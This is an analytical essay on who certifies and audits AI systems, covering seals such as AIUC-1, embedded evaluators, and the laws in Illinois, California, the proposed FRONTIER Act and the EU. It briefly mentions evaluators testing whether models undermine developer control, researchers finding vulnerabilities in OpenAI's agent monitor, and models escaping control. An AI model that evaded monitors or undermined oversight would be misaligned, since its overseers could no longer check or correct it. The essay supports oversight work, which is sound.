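In July 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the certifiers. It adds to the general rules for certifiers of management systems, notably on what auditors must know about AI and how long an audit should take. The standard should reduce false passes caused by ignorance, as with the auditor who didn't know peanuts could carry salmonella, but it doesn't change who chooses and pays the certifier. AWS and Anthropic got their first certificates before the standard existed, so the same seal may reflect different levels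 of scrutiny depending on its date.

### A seal for training data

Fairly Trained, a nonprofit, certifies only how developers source training data for generative AI, which produces text, images or music. Its *Licensed Model Certification* requires all of a model's training data to be licensed for training, openly licensed, in the public domain or owned by the developer. The same rule applies to any other model that the developer builds on or uses to make synthetic data. The developer must also check where its data comes from and keep records of what it used.

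A licence from a record label or a stock image library counts as consent for the seal, even though the musicians and photographers may not have agreed or even heard of the AI company. The seal also does not cover safety, accuracy or bias. But its claim is specific enough that it could be shown to be false, which makes it more useful than a promise of "responsible AI".

Fairly Trained bases its certification on a written submission and may ask for more information. A company with revenue above $10 million pays $500 to apply and, if certified, another $6,000 a year. These fees give Fairly Trained a reason to be lenient, although its mission of protecting creators gives it a reason to be strict.

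The low fees also limit how much the certifier can check. At $1,000 a day, $6,500 pays for six or seven days of an expert's time, and a training set can contain millions of files. A developer that left a scraped dataset out of its submission would probably get away with it at first. The lie might come out later, because artists sometimes recognise their own work in a model's output, and courts can order developers to disclose their training data in copyright cases. No similar group of outsiders has a financial reason to disprove safety claims.

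### A seal tied to insurance

AIUC-1 has a much broader scope. In *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, Limebear counts 51 requirements and 130 controls, half of them mandatory. They cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Limebear works for ElevenLabs, an AI voice company that holds the certificate and helps write the standard's requirements for voice agents.

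Certification typically takes four to eight weeks. The client first fixes any gaps in its safeguards. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) then attacks the agent with thousands of test prompts, and an outside auditor reviews all the evidence. The certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, which is an advantage over a yearly audit because developers change their products often. But Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so buyers should ask for the latest quarterly results.

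ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, or about 417 per category. If the tests were independent and an agent passed all 417 in a category, a buyer could be 95% confident that it failed less than 0.7% of the time in conditions like those in the test. Limebear's announcement gives the number of tests but not the number of failures, so its readers can't draw that conclusion. Clients get a full report, and a buyer should ask for it.

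Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC does too many jobs. It writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. In Limebear's account, however, the auditor decides whether to issue the certificate. The client chooses the auditor and, because the standard doesn't define "AI agent", also decides which product to submit and with which tools.

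AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified bad agents. This is a reasonable argument, and the same incentive made fire insurers good sponsors for Underwriters Laboratories, but it depends on who bears the losses. Suppose AIUC earns $50,000 a year from a client's certificate and policy, and a false pass adds $80,000 to expected claims. If AIUC pays all the claims itself, it loses $30,000 overall. If other insurers have taken on 80% of the risk, AIUC pays only $16,000 and comes out $34,000 ahead, at least until those insurers notice the false pass.

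AIUC can learn from frequent claims, such as those over wrong information given to customers, which tests predict trouble. It can learn very little this way about catastrophic misuse, which the standard also covers, because such cases are rare. Zeltser advises buyers to look especially closely at the evidence on safety and harm to society, because a client can meet some of those requirements with documents alone. The evidence may therefore be thinnest for rare disasters, where AIUC also learns the least from claims.

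Companies that build on a certified platform can get their own certificates quickly. Those that use ElevenLabs' platform start with up to 75% of the requirements already met, according to Limebear. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, certified its voice agent in four weeks and spent less than two hours of engineering time setting up the tests. Reusing the platform's results may simply be efficient, since there is little point in checking the same filter for every customer, but a mistake in the platform's certificate could carry over into many others.

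Clients describe the seal in its best light. UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification* says the company underwent "rigorous independent audits" by Schellman. Schellman says UiPath chose it partly because of their long-standing relationship across several certifications. That relationship probably helped Schellman understand the product, but in the factory audits, similar familiarity was associated with fewer reported violations. ElevenLabs tells business customers that they can now insure against an agent giving wrong information. That claim is more concrete than most about seals, because a customer can read the policy and see what it covers.

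| Scheme | Claim | Main evidence | Who chooses the examiner | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 audit | How often a hiring tool selects people of each race and gender | Records of the tool's selections or scores | Employer or vendor | Yearly |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company manages AI systematically | Documents, interviews and samples of records | Client | Yearly checks, three-year cycle |
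| Fairly Trained | The developer had the right to use all training data | Written submission | Fairly Trained does the work itself | Yearly |
| AIUC-1 | The agent has required safeguards and passed tests | Test attacks and documents | AIUC does the tests; the client chooses the auditor | Quarterly tests, yearly audit |

A buyer would also need to know how many applicants each scheme refuses and how many certificates it withdraws, because careful and careless schemes can issue identical badges.

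### Evaluators inside AI companies

Developers of the leading models also invite outsiders to test them for dangerous abilities and misaligned behaviour. These evaluators report their findings but don't award a seal, and there is usually no agreed standard for the model to meet.

Developers largely decide what evaluators test, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Some developers have limited evaluators' access or given them very little time. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, likewise treats when and how deeply to involve outsiders as the developer's choice. Until recently, evaluators often saw only the final version of a model shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators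 are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). They could not have caught problems that arose earlier, while the company was training the model or using it internally.

Since promising in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, Anthropic and OpenAI have gone about it differently.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

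In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its protocols cover conflict-of-interest disclosure, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them.

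NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that these pilots gave much more restricted access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the pilots, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything and the evaluators are credible. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed its project. As a result, Apollo may not be able to determine whether the models can act against users or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

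The public knows this because Apollo negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. That right may matter more than a few extra weeks of access. If Apollo could publish only its findings, readers might take "we found no sabotage" as reassurance without knowing what Apollo had been unable to examine. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid result, so that a company gains nothing by withholding information.

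An evaluator can depend on developers even if it charges them no fee. METR says that AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them, which it needs for both its own research and its evaluations. A developer that disliked a report could withdraw both. In the earlier models, continued access would be part of what an honest evaluator stands to lose.

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares an office building with some of them. An accountant with such ties would often have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

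METR's record partly addresses the worry about social ties. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and had found several new vulnerabilities. An evaluator that only wanted to please developers wouldn't have published this. But one critical report on OpenAI doesn't prove that METR would be equally tough on Anthropic, and Gyges is right that METR works there only as long as Anthropic allows it.

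Accenture sells its customers services built on Claude, so a damaging report on Claude could hurt its own business. It is far too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, and few of its consultants are likely to share an office with Anthropic's researchers. A rule against owning shares would not cover Accenture's conflict of interest, or the conflicts that come from sharing an office or depending on fees.

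Evaluators have started to set their own terms. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced a network of independent evaluators and AEF-1, a 2025 standard for the conditions evaluators need to be independent. Common terms make it harder for a developer to play small evaluators off against one another. They will do less about evaluators' own conflicts of interest unless someone else checks that evaluators comply. Kalkar and colleagues describe the bodies that could do this as still at an early stage.

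Funding is another difficulty. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls donations too unpredictable to support the field and proposes that leading developers pay into a common fund started by the Frontier Model Forum. This would make evaluators less dependent on any single developer. But the Forum belongs to the developers, so evaluators' independence would also depend heavily on who decided which of them received the money.

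### Published audits with no clear auditor

AI research often uses the word "audit" for work that would not count as an audit in accounting. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) screened 4,259 documents and reviewed 58 that dealt with how AI systems work together with other software, people or organisations. Fewer than 5% of the 58, or at most two, cited an established standard or certification. More than half did not specify who the auditor was. Nearly three-quarters used internal auditing, often because outsiders could not get access to the data or the model.

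These figures don't show that 95% of commercial AI audits lack a standard. About two-thirds of the documents proposed an audit method rather than applying an existing one. Davis and colleagues searched mostly academic databases, in November 2024, and left out ISO standards, so a paid audit under ISO/IEC 42001 or Local Law 144 would rarely appear in their results.

One audit was presented as an examination of AI systems for detecting melanoma but measured only the accuracy of the underlying models, which doesn't show how well doctors would diagnose patients with them. An audit of the drug company AstraZeneca was limited because outside suppliers had provided some of the data and models. Auditors of the hiring company Pymetrics could examine only one product, but they made that limit clear to readers.

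Fewer than 30% of the documents were about general-purpose and generative models. Even in those, auditors tended to examine either the developer's model or the product another company had built on it. Developers and their customers rarely worked together to trace faults between the model and the product. Separate certificates for the two could therefore both be correct even if nobody had tested the connection between the model and the product.

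### Documented and predicted failures

The best-documented failure in AI auditing is that companies can avoid an audit altogether. Under New York's law, employers decide whether they are covered, and the regulator missed most of the possible violations that a second reviewer found. Restricted access is also well documented. Evaluators have complained about it, and auditors have had to narrow their work because of it. The conflicts of interest created by AIUC's several roles and METR's social ties are public knowledge, but it is much less clear whether they have changed any verdict.

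The fabricated audits in the Delve case remain an allegation, and they concerned general security reports, not AI models. There is still no well-documented public case of a certifier knowingly passing an AI model that failed its standard, or of a developer changing certifiers after a refusal. Theoretical models and the record of other industries give good reason to expect both. Such cases may already exist, because AI seals are new and hardly anyone has checked the certifiers' work.

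Some checks on these certifiers would cost little. Researchers could apply to Fairly Trained with an invented model and a plausible but false list of licensed data, as American investigators did with an invented petrol-powered alarm clock. A second certifier could repeat a random sample of ISO/IEC 42001 audits without seeing the first certifier's conclusions. AIUC could compare its clients' test scores with their later insurance claims. If agents with excellent scores led to as many claims as agents that barely passed, the tests would be measuring the wrong things, and AIUC would have a financial reason to fix them.

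## Laws and bills on AI auditors

New York City requires audits of hiring tools but does not license the auditors. Illinois took the same approach in July 2026, when it became the first state to require yearly audits of the largest AI developers. In September, California enacted two laws that regulate AI auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would license assessors and require the largest developers to use them. The European Union licenses certifiers, which it calls notified bodies, but few of the most capable models will need one.

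The American texts call a licensed or designated assessor an *independent verification organisation* (IVO). The FRONTIER column below covers only the work of IVOs.

| | Illinois | California | FRONTIER Act (bill) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an examination | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | Nobody | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Makers of some high-risk systems |
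| Who chooses the auditor | Developer | Client | Developer | Client |
| Who pays | Developer | Client, but the fee can't depend on an IVO's verdict | Developer, under funding rules still to come | Client |
| Who licenses the auditor | Nobody | A state agency registers auditors and designates IVOs | US Department of Commerce | National authority |
| What the auditor may see | Everything reasonably necessary | What the client agrees to show | Everything reasonably necessary | Documents and data, and the model's internals as a last resort |
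| Who receives the report | Developer, then officials and the public (redacted) | Client | Government and developer at once, then the public (redacted) | Client; authorities learn of certificates granted and refused |
| What ends the licence | No licence to lose | Breaking the rules, conflicts of interest, false statements | Inadequate models, lost independence, outdated methods, broken rules | Failing the requirements for notified bodies |
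| Liability | Ordinary law | Ordinary law | Immunity for catastrophic losses, with a narrow exception | National law, with compulsory insurance |

In all four columns, the company under examination chooses its examiner. The texts differ much more in what happens to the examiner's findings.

### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. From 2028, the large developers among them must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident counts only if the model helped to create a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without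 human oversight, or escaped control.

An independent third party must audit the developer's compliance every year. The auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of such models, and its report must describe any important departures from the law. The bill that became the Act also required the report to name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators that compares several states' proposals.

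The audit checks whether a developer kept the commitments in its plan, which the developer writes itself. The Illinois Act lists the subjects the plan must address, such as the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, but lets the developer set those thresholds. A developer with a demanding plan could therefore fail an audit that a developer with a vague plan would pass. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates have the same weakness, but in Illinois outsiders can at least read the plan and compare it with others.

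After receiving the report, the developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. A company with annual revenue of $5 billion takes in $3 million in a little over five hours. The fines exceed the likely cost of a basic audit, so a developer has reason to hire an auditor, but they would do little to persuade it to delay a valuable model.

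### California's auditors without audits

The first version of California's SB 813 was far more ambitious than the law Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves the earlier drafts. In the first version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This presumption would have created strong demand for certificates, but it would also have given developers of dangerous models more to gain from a false pass.

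A later draft replaced this with a seven-member commission that would write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance and one for safer models. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has no commission either. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs, covering the assessors' skills, methods and independence. The law doesn't specify how safe a model must be, and a developer can operate in California without hiring an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law counts as evidence but doesn't settle the case.

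The companion law is *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026). From 2029, only auditors registered with the state may sell or conduct audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law. To register, auditors must describe their methods, list their accreditations and pay a fee, but they don't have to pass an examination. They must follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so the rule has no effect where there are none.

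The law's independence rules bar auditors from examining their own work or having a financial interest in the client, other than reasonable pay for the audit. Anyone who was responsible for the system as an employee of the client in the past 12 months can't join the audit team. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit, but the final law only bars them from seeking or negotiating one during the audit.

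Licensed accountants can meet these independence rules by following their own profession's standards. This avoids duplication, but the Delve allegations also involved audit firms that worked under professional standards. AB 1405 usefully bars all registered auditors from punishing employees who report misconduct. It also requires them to keep the evidence behind each audit for ten years, so the records will still exist if a false pass is discovered within that time.

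No California law required an independent audit of AI models when the Assembly committee's analysts reviewed the subject in July 2026. Legislators had removed such a requirement from the state's 2025 law on frontier AI before passing it. Two bills on companion chatbots, AB 2023 and SB 1119, would have required yearly audits and let the attorney general set standards for the auditors. Without mandatory audits, the registry could regulate auditors who have few customers.

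Other proposals are less developed. Virginia is studying the IVO model, and Connecticut has chosen a pilot programme. A separate Californian proposal would place auditors inside AI laboratories, which would give them better access but also expose them to the pressures of working beside the people they examine. Anthropic's framework for AI regulation, published in June 2026, would require developers of advanced models to engage independent evaluators, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The framework suggests exploring a licensing system for evaluators but would not require one.

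### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with support from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). According to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026), it grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

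The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires large developers to have a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Very large developers also need an IVO to assess continuously whether their safety plan and its implementation are good enough. An IVO could therefore criticise a weak plan even if the developer had followed it perfectly. The assessment also covers models used only internally.

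"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of both. Suppose that a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. An IVO that puts the chance of a catastrophe at 3% expects $30 billion of harm and approves the model. One that puts it at 7% expects $70 billion and objects. No available test could show which estimate is right, so a developer could find an IVO that would approve its model even if every IVO were honest. Regulations could narrow the range of acceptable methods, but someone would still have to estimate the probability.

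**Reports.** An IVO must report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer can't ask for changes to a finished report before officials see it. It has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will respond, and the IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate. The developer must forward that opinion to the Commerce Department and publish a redacted copy of the original report. If officials think the developer has removed too much, they can have the redactions reviewed.

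An IVO that discovers an earlier favourable finding no longer holds must report this within seven days. If it believes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. Otherwise, a bad report doesn't stop a release. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, give it access or respond to its report, but it leaves to later regulations whether a developer must make the recommended corrections.

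To get a licence, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan that describes its tests, methods and staff. The Commerce Department must revoke the licence if the IVO seriously departs from the plan, loses its independence or relies on methods that technology has made obsolete. It must also revoke the licence if models that the IVO verified turn out to lack adequate protection. An IVO can defend itself by showing that it found the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to carry out.

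The rule about inadequate models is a strong incentive because it can apply without a disaster, since government testers could find the weakness first. The defence could encourage IVOs to list every conceivable problem, much as manufacturers cover ladders with warnings. But the signed opinion limits this tactic because the IVO has to state whether the developer's response is adequate.

**Immunity.** Under the bill, nobody could sue a licensed IVO for losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. For example, a hospital chain that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack couldn't sue even if the IVO had lied. An IVO that followed all the rules and official recommendations would not have committed wilful misconduct, even if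 the rules were poor.

Without immunity, there might be few organisations willing to accept the work. A single claim could exceed $1 billion, and insurers have no history of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. But immunity removes much of what a dishonest IVO stands to lose. Suppose that an IVO has four equal clients and future profits worth $45 million, and that one client will leave unless it gets a false pass. Refusing costs the IVO $11.25 million. If the false pass has a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure would end the business, granting it costs $2.25 million on average. If the IVO had no immunity and courts would also order it to pay $500 million in half of the exposed cases, the average cost of the false pass would rise to $14.75 million, more than the cost of refusing.

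An IVO worth $45 million can't pay $500 million, so liability would deter it only if it had to carry insurance and careless IVOs paid higher premiums. A cap on damages might keep insurance affordable, but in this example a cap below $360 million would leave the false pass cheaper. The bill instead relies on the threat to the IVO's licence. Its section on IVOs sets fines for developers but none for IVOs.

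**Repeat assessments and market reviews.** The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. This could work like the back-checks in the Gujarat trial if officials chose cases at random and picked a second IVO themselves, but the bill requires neither. An underfunded department could leave the power unused, or let the developer choose who does the extra assessment.

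The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress each year on the number of IVOs, their capacity, their independence from the industry and the barriers to entry. The office would be well placed to examine whether developers leave strict IVOs for lenient ones, but the bill doesn't specifically require this.

**Changing IVOs.** The clauses on IVOs don't limit how often a developer may change its IVO or require a reason for the change. Neither the developer nor the IVO has to disclose that an engagement has ended. Each post-assessment report names the current IVO, so the Commerce Department would notice a new name but might not learn why the old IVO left. The department could close this gap using its broad power to make further rules.

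The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and officials may raise that threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, developers can build more capable models that the bill doesn't cover.

### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly because of its use, for instance in hiring or as a safety component of a machine. It often doesn't require an outside examiner even for high-risk systems. The maker of a hiring tool can assess its own product, although the same tool would need an independent bias audit in New York City. Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may have to be examined by an outside body, called a notified body, but a maker that fully applies the relevant European standards can usually assess its own system instead. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing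 approval process for those products.

The rules for notified bodies have applied since 2 August 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026 and August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the dates to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. This gives notified bodies more time to recruit experts, but people who deal with these systems must wait longer for protection.

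National authorities designate notified bodies and can suspend or withdraw the designation. The bodies can't have a stake in the systems they assess or offer consultancy that would compromise their independence. Most must carry liability insurance, so the European approach is nearly the opposite of the FRONTIER Act's immunity. Notified bodies can examine training data and run their own tests, but they can access a model's internals only if other ways of checking it have proved insufficient.

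General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules and don't need a notified body. For the riskiest of them, a voluntary code of practice describes when developers should bring in independent assessors. While the Commission was preparing the code, interface, a European think tank, wanted it to require outside assessment by default and exempt only developers that couldn't find a qualified assessor within four weeks. It also wanted the EU's AI Office to accredit assessors. A fixed search period is a sensible way to start a requirement before enough assessors exist, because it gives new ones a reason to enter the market. But if developers could set the terms, they could avoid scrutiny by making them unattractive and then reporting that nobody had applied.

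### The case for competing verifiers

The IVO model draws on an idea from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Governments often lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI, and advances in technology may make the rules outdated before they take effect. Letting companies regulate themselves leaves the public without protection. Hadfield and Clark propose that governments decide what results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy services from one of these regulators but could choose which one.

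Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, promotes voluntary verification. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which government sets standards for outcomes, licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) compete to verify that those standards are met, and AI companies opt in to earn a trusted signal and "legal clarity". This separates the developer, the tester and the owner of the standard. Fathom says it takes no money from corporations, which would remove one obvious conflict of interest, but it still has a stake in the system after working on it for two years.

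Competition could improve how IVOs test models. Suppose one IVO needs six weeks to test a model and another develops an equally accurate method that takes one week. Developers would prefer the faster IVO, and models would be no less safe. A government agency with no competitors would have less reason to look for the faster method.

But this depends on the government being able to tell an efficient IVO from a lenient one. A strict IVO might approve models that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per year, while a lenient one allows 1 in 100. If each IVO oversees five models for ten years, the strict one has a 95% chance of a record without catastrophes, and the lenient one still has a 60% chance. The government would probably see two clean records, so it would have to judge the IVOs by other evidence, such as repeat tests or how many planted faults each finds.

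### A race to leniency

Developers are the customers in this market, so IVOs may compete to please them. The market would also be very small. If five developers met the FRONTIER Act's thresholds and three IVOs shared them, each IVO would have one or two clients. By the earlier calculation for clients that threaten to leave, an IVO that small stays honest only if a false pass has at least an even chance of being exposed. Adding IVOs would increase competition but make each IVO depend even more on each client. Tech Policy Press similarly notes that many existing assessors are small and vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they evaluate.

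Hadfield and Clark propose that government supervise the private regulators. The FRONTIER Act provides much of this supervision through direct reporting, repeat assessments and the threat of losing the licence. These measures raise the chance of detection, and a large accounting firm with plenty of other work would also depend less on any one developer. But the developer still chooses its assessor, so assessors would still be tempted to become the one it prefers.

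The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that Anthropic's June framework also suggests paying evaluators with government money or from a common fund. But developers would still engage the evaluators, so this wouldn't remove the temptation either.

### Too few experts

Business groups told California legislators that the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards and resources. The groups had an interest in avoiding new duties, but more sympathetic observers describe a similar problem. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found the field fragmented and its work largely ad hoc. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intend, so training more people to run them wouldn't be enough.

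Supporters can reply that auditors won't appear until somebody needs them. Illinois has allowed until 2028 for a market to develop. The FRONTIER Act would give developers a year to hire an IVO, starting only once the Commerce Department had licensed one that could take on a client. The Act would also let an IVO subcontract specialist work while remaining responsible for the result.

That timetable could go wrong if only one small IVO qualified, because every very large developer would need an assessor within a year and the department would face pressure to approve weaker applicants. But a shortage would also give an IVO with a waiting list less reason to grant a false pass, because it could replace a client it lost.

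### A registry before a standard

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of AB 1405, arguing that there were no objective standards for judging AI auditors. Its representative warned that a registry without standards would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal, a site that covers public meetings. The risk is real because registered auditors must show their registration number in every advertisement, and many buyers will probably take it as a sign of state approval. AB 1405 requires the registry, but not the advertisements, to carry a notice that the state doesn't endorse any auditor.

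The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supports AI regulation, called the bill a good first step at the same hearing. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology also described the two California laws as a first step, but told CIO Dive that safety audits work best when there is a defined set of expectations. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* argues that every recognised assurance profession developed through experience, often over decades and after failures. For example, American investors had no standardised way to check companies' accounts before the securities laws of 1933 and 1934.

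The Chamber objected to AB 1405 because standards were missing, but it also objected to the SB 813 commission that would have supplied them, partly because it believed seven people couldn't have the necessary expertise. Legislators dropped the commission, so the standards were still missing. TechNet, a technology trade group, preferred to wait for national and international standards and warned about conflicting state rules. SB 813 partly answers that concern by directing the agency to follow existing standards where practicable and accept reports prepared for similar requirements.

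A registry is still worth having before the standards are complete, since it gives whistleblowers somewhere to report and lets officials remove auditors who break the rules. But buyers would be less likely to misread it if auditors' advertisements had to say that the state had not tested their competence. The timetable could also help, because the criteria for IVOs are due a year before the registry opens. The agency can adopt further professional standards for registered auditors, though licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead. If the agency adopts none, the Chamber's warning may prove right.

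### A developer that dismisses its auditor

Suppose a very large developer hires an auditor, Alder, to examine its safeguards against cyberattacks, and Alder finds them inadequate. The developer ends the contract and hires Birch, an auditor known for milder reports, which finds the same safeguards acceptable. How much the public learns depends mostly on whether the developer dismisses Alder before or after it delivers its report.

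**In Illinois**, once an auditor delivers its report on the required yearly audit, the developer must publish a redacted version and send it to the state. The developer can hire a different auditor the following year, but readers will be able to compare the two reports. If the developer instead dismisses the first auditor after hearing its conclusions in a meeting but before it writes them down, there is no report to publish. A replacement can complete that year's audit, and its report doesn't have to mention the first auditor. Findings about weaknesses in the developer's plan may also never be published, because the audit only has to judge compliance.

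**In California**, the developer can hide even a finished report. AB 1405 requires Alder to give the report to the client and keep the evidence, but doesn't require Alder to send the report to the state. If Alder is a designated IVO, its yearly report to the agency and the legislature covers its methods, governance and funding, but not its findings about particular clients. The developer can put Birch's verdict in its marketing without mentioning Alder. If someone later sues the developer, Birch's audit may count in the developer's favour, and the plaintiff may not know to ask for Alder's report.

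Under the FRONTIER Act, Alder's finished report would reach the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. If the developer dismissed Alder the next day, the department would still have the report, and the developer would still have to publish it and give the department Alder's opinion on the developer's response. Officials could order another assessment, and Birch would risk its licence if it approved inadequate safeguards.

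The developer would have more success if it acted early. An IVO might work for up to six months before its first report. If the developer dismissed Alder in the fifth month, Birch could start over, and the clauses on IVOs would not require Alder to hand over its unfinished work. Alder would have to alert the government to an imminent catastrophic risk, but not to an ordinary weakness it was still investigating. The developer would need to have Birch ready, because a gap between IVOs could cost it up to $1 million a day.

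**In the European Union**, the developer probably wouldn't need a notified body for a general-purpose model. If it were selling a facial recognition system that did need one, it would have to declare that it had not submitted the same application to another body. If Alder refused a certificate, it would have to inform the national authority and other notified bodies, so Birch should know about the refusal. But the AI Act has no rule for a developer that withdraws its application just before the decision. The EU's medical device rules are better here because they require notified bodies to tell each other about such withdrawals and manufacturers to disclose them when they apply elsewhere.

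Under American securities law, a listed company that dismisses its financial auditor normally has four business days to announce it. The company must disclose important disagreements with the auditor from the previous two years and ask the auditor for a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account. A similar rule for AI would let a developer explain that its auditor was slow or overpriced, while giving the auditor a chance to reply. Anthropic's June framework would partly do this by letting evaluators publish concerns about how a developer behaved during the review.

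Disclosure would not help if Alder expected to be dismissed and softened its report to keep the client. There would be no change of auditor to announce, and the report would look like any other favourable one. To prevent this, someone other than the developer would have to choose the auditor, as the researchers did in the Gujarat trial. None of the four texts requires that for a commercial AI developer.
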